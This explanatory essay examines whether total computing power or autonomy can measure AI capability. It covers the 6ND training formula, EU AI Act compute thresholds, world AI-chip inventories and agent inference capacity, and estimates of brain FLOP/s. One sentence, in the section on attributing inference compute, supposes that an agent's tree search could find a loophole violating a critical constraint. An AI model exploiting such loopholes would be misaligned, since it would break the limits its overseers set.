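# Measuring AI capability by total computing power and by autonomy

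## The basic ideas: computing power, capability and autonomy

An AI system's capability is the best it can do on a stated set of tasks. Testing capability is slow and expensive, and the result depends on the tasks, so people often use one of two simpler measures. One is computing power, meaning either the amount of arithmetic used to make a model or the amount all the world's AI chips could do. The other is autonomy, the degree to which a system works without human direction, approval or correction. Each can be stated briefly, as a number of chips or a level on a scale. But can either one measure how capable AI is?

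Regulators already use computing power as a measure of AI capability. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, the law presumes that a model is at least as capable as the most advanced models if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, objects that such a threshold misses systems whose abilities come mainly from computation after training, and proposes that regulators consider how long a system acts on its own.

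### Work and rate

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. The number of FLOP measures how much computation is done, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures how fast a chip does it. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an introduction to the subject, compares the number of operations to the distance of a trip, which takes more or less time depending on the vehicle. Some papers express an amount of computation as a rate multiplied by a time. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses the petaflop/s-day, the amount a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs in 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

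The small "s" at the end of "FLOPs" is easy to misread because it may mark a plural or stand for "second". The law firm WilmerHale's client note *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) mistakenly describes training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", although training compute is a total rather than a rate.

Even counting operations depends on conventions. Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research group Epoch AI, counts that pair as two FLOP, in line with chip specifications, and warns that some measuring software counts it as one. A chip can also typically do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch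 AI's large database of AI models, does not adjust for this. Two training runs with the same FLOP count may therefore have needed quite different amounts of hardware time.

Chips also fall well short of their advertised speed, because they wait for data from memory and from each other. So anyone estimating work from hardware has to multiply four things, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, set out:

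work = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × time × share of the peak achieved

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or some 41% of its peak. Together, that many chips perform about 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The full training run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which would take about 67 days at that rate without a pause.

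Work and rate come apart again when the subject shifts from one model to the world's hardware. The training compute of a model is a finished quantity of work. A stock of chips is a capacity, and its owners divide it among training, experiments, serving customers and standing idle. A million H100s at the efficiency Meta achieved could repeat the Llama 3 run in about 26 hours, and the result would be Llama 3 again. (Adding up a stock of unlike chips takes a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent.)

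### Training a model and running it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The ratio varies with the text and with the software that splits it. For example, the 16.2 billion words that Kaplan and colleagues collected became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token. The model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model with its parameters fixed.

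For most language models a short formula gives the training compute. Call the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. To make one prediction, each parameter multiplies one number, and the model adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so a forward pass costs about 2N FLOP per token. Learning from the error takes a backward pass, which has two jobs in each layer of the network: working out how that layer's own parameters should change, and working out what error signal to hand to the layer before. Each job costs about as much as the forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N per token, and over the whole training run

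training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the figure Meta published. Erben and colleagues compare this with a fuller calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. An error of that size hardly matters in arguments about AI progress, which usually concern factors of ten.

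The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the tokens before it. The computation this step requires grows with the length of the text. According to the formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, attention in a model with Llama 3's dimensions adds about 4% to the computation for a forward pass on 8,192 tokens, the length Meta used for most of the training, and around two thirds at 131,072 tokens. The simple rule is therefore more reliable for ordinary training than for work on very long documents.

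The rule also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N must count only those active parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters that activates 40 billion per token needs about a tenth as much training compute per token as a dense model of the same total size. With this change, 6ND is still in everyday use, and *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation".

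A bigger problem is that developers do not always publish N and D. Outsiders must then estimate compute from reports about chips and dates, or from test scores. Epoch AI labels its least certain estimates "speculative", with a 90% range from about 31 times lower to 31 times higher. Its estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is one of these. Using compute inferred from test scores to show that compute predicts test scores would be circular, so Epoch AI advises leaving such entries out of that analysis.

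Running a finished model needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2N FLOP for each token that the model reads or writes. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Dividing 6ND by 2N gives 3D, so this model would have to process some 45 trillion tokens before its inference compute equaled its training compute. A popular model can process that many. Training compute stops growing when training ends, but inference compute has no natural total because it depends on how many people use the model and how much work each of them asks for. Osogami adds that it is hard to say where one run of inference ends, because a system can store its results and use them again later.

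### What an agent is, and what autonomy can mean

A language model on its own turns text into more text. An agent is a model run in a loop with tools. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation. The model selects an action, such as running a program or searching a website, and the software carries it out and returns the result. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or somebody stops it. A chatbot's reply has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can go from one action to the next without waiting for a person, which raises the question of how to supervise it.

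There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The textbook definition that Osogami quotes covers anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators, which would seem to include a thermostat. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses a narrower definition that makes agents easier to count. It defines an agent as an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions.

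When people call an agent autonomous, they may be referring to its capability (whether it could finish the job alone), the autonomy it has been granted (what its owner permits it to do unsupervised), or the autonomy it exercises (what it actually does unsupervised).

A coding agent may be able to find a fault in a website, repair it, test the repair and install it on the live site. Its owner may still require an engineer to approve the installation, and the engineers may only give it ten-minute tasks. If the owner drops the approval rule, the agent will have more permission but the same ability. Its use will also stay the same if the engineers keep giving it only ten-minute tasks.

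Human workplaces routinely separate capability from autonomy. An employee may be fully able to do a task and still need approval for it, as Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from staff at ExxonMobil. Under their procedure, a reviewer first rates what the system can do, which sets an upper limit on its autonomy. The reviewer then decides how much autonomy to allow within that limit, based on the risk, who would answer for a failure, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The same agent could reasonably get a lot of autonomy to change code in a repository, because those changes are easy to reverse, but very little to send commands to an industrial chemical process.

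In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. Everyday examples support this. A thermostat can run a heating system for years without supervision, but nobody considers it intelligent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requires users to approve each action unless they change the default, however capable the underlying model is.

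Still, owners presumably give more freedom to systems that have done well with less, so capability, permission and use will tend to rise together, which makes it tempting to infer one from another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, observes that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a figure labelled "autonomy" may well measure capability. One example is the widely quoted time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which an AI is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. It measures how hard a task the agent can manage, and Anthropic rightly warns against reading it as the time an agent spends running.

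### Four tests for a measure

In psychology, a measure has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to. A measure can be precise and correlate with a quantity without being a valid measure of it. A bathroom scale is precise, and heavier people are taller on average, but a scale does not measure height. A measure of AI capability needs a clear unit, a rule for adding up amounts, a stable relation to capability, and a fair comparison with people.

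A unit is clear if two competent people who use it to measure the same system get the same answer. FLOP comes close, provided that they agree on the conventions and know the relevant facts about the model. Levels of autonomy are weaker units because they are ranks. Level 4 is higher than level 2, but that doesn't mean it represents twice as much autonomy.

Totals for whole countries or the whole world are problematic because operations can be added together, but it is less clear that abilities can. Erben and colleagues consider a developer that combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The training compute sums to 10^26 FLOP, but they recommend counting only the largest of the ten, because the combination draws on abilities the parts already had and does not necessarily create new ones. They admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.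 Permission to work autonomously can't be added either, since two agents that are each allowed to work alone for an hour do not make one that is allowed to work alone for two hours.

A measure has a stable relation to capability only if a given reading means much the same next year, and for models that other people built by other methods. Compute has trouble meeting this condition because it is an input, like hours of study before an exam. Better methods and data produce the same ability with less arithmetic, so a fixed number of FLOP yields more capability over time. The AI Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities", reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, covers capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard moves with every new release, while the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP stays fixed until someone amends it. Erben and colleagues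 accept that the link between compute and capability is imperfect and has weakened, but defend compute as the best proxy available before a model's release. Autonomy is unstable because it mixes ability with permission, and a manager can quickly change the permission without anyone touching the model.

A fair comparison between people and machines requires a quantity that both have and conditions that favour neither. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so a FLOP/s figure for a brain estimates the computing power needed to imitate one, and it depends on which features of the brain the estimator thinks are worth imitating. For autonomy, the conditions are the problem, because few employees work entirely independently. They ask colleagues, check with a manager and wait for approval, often on the tasks that matter most. An agent that must finish a test without help works under a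 stricter rule than they do, but usually on a much tidier task.

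## Adding up AI computing power

Adding up computing power looks like bookkeeping: multiply the number of chips of each kind by their speed and sum the results. But a chip has several speeds, and which one matters depends on the job. In November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measured the growth of the world's AI chips in two ways. Their total speed at 8-bit arithmetic had risen 2.6 times in a year, while their capacity to run agents had risen 4.6 times. Both figures describe the same chips. (Li works at Epoch AI, which also keeps a detailed public count of chip sales.)

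### Putting unlike chips in one unit

The H100-equivalent expresses a chip's arithmetic speed as a multiple of the H100's. Epoch AI's sales table counts the H100's predecessor, the A100, as about 0.32 of an H100, and AMD's rival MI300X as about 1.32. In its third fiscal quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the chips it makes for Google, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* counts as 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 each on average.

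Such exchange rates hold only at one number precision, because some chips gain more speed from shorter numbers than others do. Nvidia's GB300 does about 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026). It can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at about 15 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, a figure derived from the rack specifications in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so it runs a 4-bit model at its 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. For a model that works well enough with 4-bit numbers, a GB300 is therefore equivalent to about 7.5 H100s rather than 2.5. Either rate is defensible if the same one is used throughout a total.

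The unit also refers to peak speed. Chips fall short of their peak by varying percentages, which can distort comparisons. Epoch AI fitted a model of inference to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight language model, on Nvidia chips. The fit suggests that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic speed when arithmetic was the limit, but only 30% of their peak memory speed when memory was the limit.

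### Memory and the links between chips

When a model writes an answer, memory is usually what holds it back. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored as an 8-bit number. At one byte per parameter it occupies 70 GB, which just fits into the H100's 80 GB of memory. To produce a single token, the chip has to move all 70 GB from its memory to its arithmetic units, and it can move 3.35 TB per second. With one user, it can therefore write at most

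3.35 TB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens per second

Each token takes about 2 × 70 billion operations, so 48 tokens a second need about 6.7 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The chip's 8-bit peak is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so it is using about 0.3% of its peak, and doubling that peak would not generate this user's tokens any faster.

The same calculation shows how badly an exchange rate based on arithmetic speed can mislead. Nvidia designed its H20 for sale to China. The chip's arithmetic is slow enough to satisfy US export rules, but its memory moves about 4 TB per second. An H20 could serve our single user at about 57 tokens per second, faster than the H100, yet Epoch AI's table counts it as 0.15 of an H100.

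Operators get around the memory limit by serving many users at once. The chip reads the parameters once and uses them to compute every user's next token, so the arithmetic grows with the number of users while the memory traffic for parameters stays the same. In the example, it would take about 300 users to keep the arithmetic units busy. But each conversation also needs its own memory, the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. The model takes up 70 GB, which leaves 10 GB on the H100 for all the users' caches.

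Epoch AI analyzes a larger example, the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 linked GB200 chips. It estimates the time for each stage as the longer of the time to do the arithmetic and the time to move the data. Arithmetic limits the speed of reading a prompt, because the chips process all the prompt's tokens together and reuse each parameter thousands of times. Moving data limits the speed of writing an answer, because tokens come one after another and each needs a fresh pass through the parameters. While writing one user's answer, a well-run system uses the idle arithmetic units to read another user's prompt. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, adding users increases the rack's total output up to about 870 users. Beyond that, arithmetic is the limit and each extra user slows the others down. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches that limit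 at 130 users, because the arithmetic needed for attention grows faster than the prompt does.

These details greatly change the world total. Epoch AI estimates that K2.6, running on every GB200 and GB300 sold by the end of 2025, could generate about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts. The estimate falls to 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts and to 500 million with 128,000-token prompts, which are closer to what agents need. Output therefore varies 40-fold with prompt length, even though the chips and their peak FLOP/s stay the same.

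Links between chips matter because a large model has to be spread over several chips, which constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells chips of the same generation in groups of eight and in groups of 72. Nexithon Technologies reports an Epoch AI estimate that each chip in the larger group has about 1.9 times the capacity to run agents as each chip in the smaller one. A sum of FLOP/s cannot reflect that difference because the chips are the same.

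The speed of a given model on given hardware depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies describes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin system published by MLCommons, an industry group that runs hardware benchmarks. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system generated 48,929 tokens per second in total, but only about 32 per second for each user, and the first token took more than nine seconds to arrive for one request in ten. With five simultaneous requests, the total was 804 tokens per second, or about 161 per user, and the first token arrived within a fifth of a second for nine requests in ten. The system's capacity therefore varies 60-fold depending on how long users will wait. One way to get a single figure is to set limits on waiting times in advance and count only the requests that meet them, a measure engineers call goodput.

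The total also depends on which chips are counted. Idle chips add to the computing power the world has available, but not to the amount it uses. Gaming cards and phones have a lot of combined computing power, but home internet connections are far too slow for splitting a large model across thousands of them. Owners keep running old chips until they would rather use the electricity for new ones, and sales figures don't show when that happens. Epoch AI's table avoids some of these choices by listing only sales of AI chips for data centers.

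### Which computation belongs to a model

The formula 6ND gives the amount of arithmetic in one training run, but a model's training total is harder to work out because few models come from just one run. Developers start with pre-training, a long stage on general text, and continue with fine-tuning, a shorter stage on specially chosen data. They may also use other models to write some of the training text, or build on a model someone else trained.

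The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital to the Act explains that this includes work meant to enhance a model's capabilities before release, such as pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines follow that reading. Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 8 × 10^23 on having another model write training text, and 5 × 10^23 on fine-tuning. Pre-training alone is below the Act's threshold of 10^25, but the cumulative total of 1.03 × 10^25 is above it. Under a separate rule of thumb in the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes responsible as a provider if its changes take more than a third of the original training compute.

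In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that raise or preserve a model's capability while saving training compute, and they propose a correction for each. Fine-tuning is the mildest case, since it mostly sharpens abilities the model already has and took less than 10% of the original compute in the three model families they plot. They estimate that it measurably improves performance, by about 2%, when it reaches 14.4% of the original compute, and they recommend that US regulators start counting it at 15%.

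Reusing earlier models leaves a wider gap. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse can reduce the computing power needed for training by up to a factor of about ten. A student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP might perform like a model trained from scratch with 2 × 10^25, although its own total is a fifth of the EU's threshold. When they wrote, neither the AI Act nor the American executive order then in force (since repealed) made clear whether reuse counts if the teacher is below the threshold.

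Developers can also add parameters to a smaller trained model and continue training it, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute. Or they can shift work from training to inference. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer that uses 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute typically needs only about a hundredth of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

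These corrections are rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out, they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure savings in compute. The savings also may not multiply when a developer combines several techniques, as most developers of large models presumably do. Still, a tenfold error from distillation is far larger than the 6% difference between the 6ND formula and a fuller calculation for Llama 3.

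It is harder to decide whether to count discarded runs. A failed run that left nothing to reuse adds nothing to the released model's parameters. But when a developer trains twenty small models to find good settings for a big one, those runs improve the big model. An estimate of the total computation used to develop a model should include such runs. An estimate meant for comparing models by the computation used to train them should probably leave them out, if only because outsiders rarely know about them.

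No rule for attributing compute suits every purpose, because a rule that works well for a single model can distort a sum over many. If ten student models learn from one teacher model, it is reasonable to attribute some of the teacher's training compute to each student. But adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total would count the same operations ten times, or eleven with the teacher's own entry. An industry-wide sum has to count each run once, so it can't also describe what went into each model.

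Inference compute is even harder to attribute. Osogami gives the example of several companies running the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing of each other. The agent uses tree search, which explores many possible sequences of steps, partly at random. Each company's computation may be modest, but more searches raise the chance that one of them finds the best solution, as well as the chance that one finds a loophole that violates a critical constraint. It is unclear whether a regulator should count these as many small runs or one large one. Stored results can also hide computation, since an agent that retrieves a plan may use almost none itself, even if a different agent used a great deal to produce the plan.

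Agents that keep learning make it hard to separate training from inference. In Osogami's example, an agent searches at length for a good sequence of steps, then fine-tunes its language model to produce that sequence directly. The inference used in the search has become part of training, and the agent can now get the same result with less compute. Even an exact total of computing power would be hard to interpret, because researchers have studied how results improve with inference compute for only a few methods, and the improvement depends on the task and the model. Osogami offers arguments rather than measurements, but the mechanisms are ordinary engineering practice, so the difficulty seems real.

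### Inventories of the world's chips

Counting the world's chips avoids the attribution problem, since it does not matter whose model a chip is working on. People were making such counts long before the present AI industry existed. In a study published in 2012, Hilbert and López drew up a detailed inventory of computing technologies and estimated that the world's capacity grew from 7.3 × 10^14 instructions per second in 1986 to about 2 × 10^20 in 2007. An instruction is not quite the same as a floating-point operation, but the two are close enough for a comparison of this size. Special-purpose chips accounted for 32 times as much of the 2007 total as general-purpose computers did, so a count that leaves them out includes only about 3% of the capacity.

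AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, estimated the world's computing power from spending on hardware. It estimated that the world spent between $300 billion and $1,500 billion on computer hardware in 2015. The cheapest hardware cost about $3 for each 10^9 FLOP/s, so a year's spending would buy between 10^20 and 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s. AI Impacts multiplied this range by three, assuming that hardware lasts three years. It then lowered the bottom of the range because not all hardware is that cheap and people had probably bought less in earlier years. It raised the bottom again to match the 2007 inventory because the world is unlikely to have lost capacity since then. The result was 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s for all computers at the end of 2015.

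Oddly, as AI Impacts points out, the method implies less total hardware for a given year's spending when purchases grow faster, because earlier years contribute less. If purchases grow 2.5 times a year, three years of purchases total 1.56 times the latest year's, compared with three times if purchases were constant. The bottom of the range also implies that world capacity did not grow at all between 2007 and 2015, after rising by more than 60% a year for two decades. AI Impacts found this surprising, and has since added a warning that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The figure is of historical interest but is not a suitable baseline for growth today.

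An earlier estimate by Vipul Naik, extrapolated from the 2007 inventory, was 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s. AI Impacts rejected this figure because it calculated that owning that much hardware would have cost at least 13% of the world's annual output.

Epoch AI counts chips instead of dollars, and only AI chips. For each designer, product and quarter, its table gives an estimated number of units, a conversion to H100-equivalents and, in most cases, a range. It estimates about 681,000 units for Nvidia's H100 and H200 in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range from 580,000 to 797,000. The numbers for other companies are less reliable. Epoch AI has no revenue-based model for Huawei, and warns readers not to take the ranges on its chips "too literally". It marks Amazon's older chips as "more speculative" and gives no range for them. Since Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total, these weaknesses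 affect comparisons between countries or companies more than the world figure.

The rows for 2022 to 2024 add up to between six and seven million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that the stock then tripled in 2025, which makes about 20 million by the end of that year. It also estimates that about 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s made up roughly 40% of the world's supply at that time. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, that gives a world total of about 21 million. Both totals depend on Epoch AI's estimates, so their agreement checks the arithmetic but not the sales data.

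In 16-bit arithmetic, 20 million H100s have a peak speed of about 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. That is between 13 and 100 times the 2015 estimate for all the world's computers, but the older estimate probably counts operations on numbers with more bits, which would account for part of the difference. Retired chips hardly affect the 2025 total. All the chips in Epoch AI's table for 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, so leaving them all out would lower the total by only about 8%.

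Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. This rate is easy to confuse with growth in the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put at 2.5 times a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. Those additions grew about six-fold in 2023. After a surge like that, total capacity keeps growing faster than the additions for a while, because it started so small, and then its growth slows toward theirs. The estimates fit this pattern. Total capacity tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Growth in the additions may be slowing further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and Bogaart and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

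### Why capacity to run agents grew faster

All the totals so far count only arithmetic. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload, similar to the work of agents, each type of chip can handle. It expresses the result as a multiple of a GB300, just as an H100-equivalent expresses arithmetic speed as a multiple of an H100. To measure the world's capacity, Li combined the index with Epoch AI's data on chip sales. The total in H100-equivalents uses the same sales data but weights each type of chip by its arithmetic speed instead of its index score.

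The weights differ a great deal. According to Nexithon Technologies' account of the index, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The groups of 72 chips explain a factor of about 1.9. Much of the rest presumably comes from memory, since agents work with very long texts. An agent repairing a program, for instance, reads files, runs tests and keeps the results in its conversation, which grows with every step. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, explains that the KV caches of such long conversations fill the chips' fast memory, and operators then have to move some of the caches to slower storage.

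A moderate increase in memory per chip can make room for many more conversations, roughly 16 times as many in the case of Kimi K2.6. At 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 500 GB. A group of eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, which leaves 140 GB for conversation caches, or 17.5 GB per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 GB, which leaves about 280 GB per chip. The GB300 has only 3.6 times as much memory as the H100 but 16 times as much room for caches, because the model takes up most of the H100 group's memory and very little of the rack's. By Epoch AI's figures for this model, the cache for a 128,000-token conversation needs about 4.5 GB, so the H100s could hold about four such conversations per chip and the GB300s more than sixty.

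With such unequal weights, one stock of chips can easily have two growth rates. Imagine a company with 100 H100s and 25 GB300s that buys another 104 GB300s over the following year. (These numbers are invented to reproduce the two rates. The real stock contains many kinds of chip.)

| | At the start | A year later | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 100 H100s, 25 GB300s | 100 H100s, 129 GB300s | |
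| 8-bit arithmetic, in H100s | 162.5 | 422.5 | 2.6× |
| Capacity to run agents, in H100s | 725 | 3,325 | 4.6× |

The old H100s provide 62% of the capacity at the start when it is measured by arithmetic, but only 14% when it is measured by work on agents. The purchases therefore add to a substantial base by the first measure, but far exceed the H100s' capacity by the second.

The gap between the two growth rates should therefore close unless chips keep changing. If the company buys only GB300s in the second year and its arithmetic capacity again grows 2.6-fold, its capacity to run agents will grow about threefold. Li also expects the 4.6-fold growth rate to slow. A new generation of chips with another jump in memory or faster links could widen the gap again.

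The figure of 4.6 depends on the workload that the index holds fixed, and a workload of short questions would give a GB300 less of an advantage. In Epoch AI's earlier model, from May 2026, capacity grew 3.4 times a year for both short and long prompts. The model assumed that memory bandwidth would keep growing 4.1 times a year and arithmetic 3.4 times, and that the slower of the two would limit growth in the long run. But it assumed racks of 72 chips throughout and accounted for the links between chips only through a general correction for inefficiency, so it could not capture the gain from replacing groups of eight chips with those racks. The index seems the better guide to what happened that year. The exact factor is less certain than the direction, since chips with more memory and better links clearly do more of this work than one would expect from their FLOP/s.

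### How the chips are used

A world total measures how much computing power owners have, not who uses it. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute goes to users other than the top AI companies. This may change, since it estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing around fourfold a year, faster than the world's stock grew in 2025. The total also doesn't show how concentrated computing power is. A company that controlled half of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents could use that half to train one model, which no company could do if a thousand companies each had a small share of the same total. Location partly shows who can use the computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, but a company can rent chips in a country where it has no data center of its own.

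Demand is also a poor guide to how heavily chips are used. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second, read and written combined. If they read eight tokens for each one they write, they write around 0.6 billion per second. The world's newest chips, the GB200s and GB300s, could alone write 20 billion per second with short prompts, or 0.5 billion with very long ones. These chips might therefore be almost idle or overloaded, depending on a prompt length that nobody outside the companies knows.

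A busy chip may also be doing work it could have avoided. Nexithon Technologies reports a test by WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius. They ran an eight-chip machine for eight hours at a time, serving 512 sessions drawn from real coding work by agents. When the machine kept its caches only in the chips' own memory, it ran out of room and discarded some of them. As a result, 60% of its work in reading prompts went into text it had already processed in the same session. A record of how busy the chips were would have counted this repeated work as use. With a shared store for old caches, the same chips wrote 3.7 times as many tokens per hour, and the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA has an obvious interest in this result, but SemiAnalysis describes the same mechanism.

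Some of an agent's work, such as running a program or searching a website, happens on ordinary processors instead of AI chips while the model waits. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that researchers at the University of Edinburgh, its supercomputing center EPCC and Imperial College London designed to capture this. It times the whole system, separates the model's computation from the wait for tools, and reports cost and accuracy alongside speed. The team chose not to rank hardware by a single score because the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest.

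## Comparing AI hardware with human brains

At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips, equivalent to about 20 million H100s, had a combined peak speed of some 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. People often interpret such a number by dividing it by the computing power of a human brain, but estimates of that power differ by many factors of ten.

There is no direct way to measure a brain in FLOP/s. Probably the most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software.

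Carlsmith considers "How many FLOP/s is a brain equivalent to?" an ill-posed question. He compares it to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. An engineer might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to build another bridge across the same river, but no number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel one. The engineer also hasn't shown that 100,000 bricks are necessary, since a better design might need fewer. People who talk about "the FLOP/s of the brain" may mean the computing power needed to do its tasks, to do them the way a brain does, or to do them with software that somebody could realistically create.

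### Counting signals between neurons

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along a thin fiber. The fiber branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses, where an arriving spike makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Carlsmith's main method assumes that a process inside a cell matters to thinking only if it affects the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduced those signals could leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The basic calculation is

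FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

low end: 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13

high end: 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17

The first factor comes from anatomy. The brain has around 10^11 neurons, each with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The firing rate is harder to measure, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, but spikes use a lot of energy, which limits the average rate. Carlsmith relies on a 2003 study by Lennie, who calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Lennie put the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second.

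The number of operations per spike is largely a matter of judgment. At its simplest, a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which a computer can imitate with one addition. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough. He allows up to 100 FLOP for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over time. (One researcher he cites, Sarpeshkar, budgets 40 FLOP for that alone.)

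Carlsmith also allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires, which again comes to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He thinks learning plausibly fits in the same range, partly because many of the changes involved are slow, but he counts it as a major source of uncertainty. He expects other kinds of signal to add little. Chemicals that diffuse through brain tissue, for example, mostly act slowly and on whole groups of cells. Glia, the cells that surround and support neurons, seem to process some information, but by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which would be odd if glia did most of the brain's information processing.

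The true requirement could still lie outside this range. It could be higher because the calculation counts no operations for a synapse that is not receiving a spike. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, each requiring at least one operation. The requirement could also be lower, because a brain may use many unreliable neurons for a job that a chip can do with a single number.

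The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a lower figure, using an analogy from video games. A perfect imitation of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 console with a 3 MHz processor, needed a 3 GHz computer to run at full speed, but looser imitations had run the same games well on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s. Byrnes thinks 10^14 FLOP/s is a very conservative upper limit for running an AI as good at science as John von Neumann.

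David Dalrymple, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, puts the figure about 1,000 times higher than Byrnes does, mainly because of learning. He guesses that each compartment of a neuron contains about ten interacting quantities that change around 100 times per second. That makes 1,000 operations per second for each synapse, or 10^17 for 10^14 synapses. He and Byrnes start from the same number of synapses, but their estimates fall near opposite ends of Carlsmith's range.

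Better neuroscience could narrow the gap, but neuroscientists still have much to learn. Researchers have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

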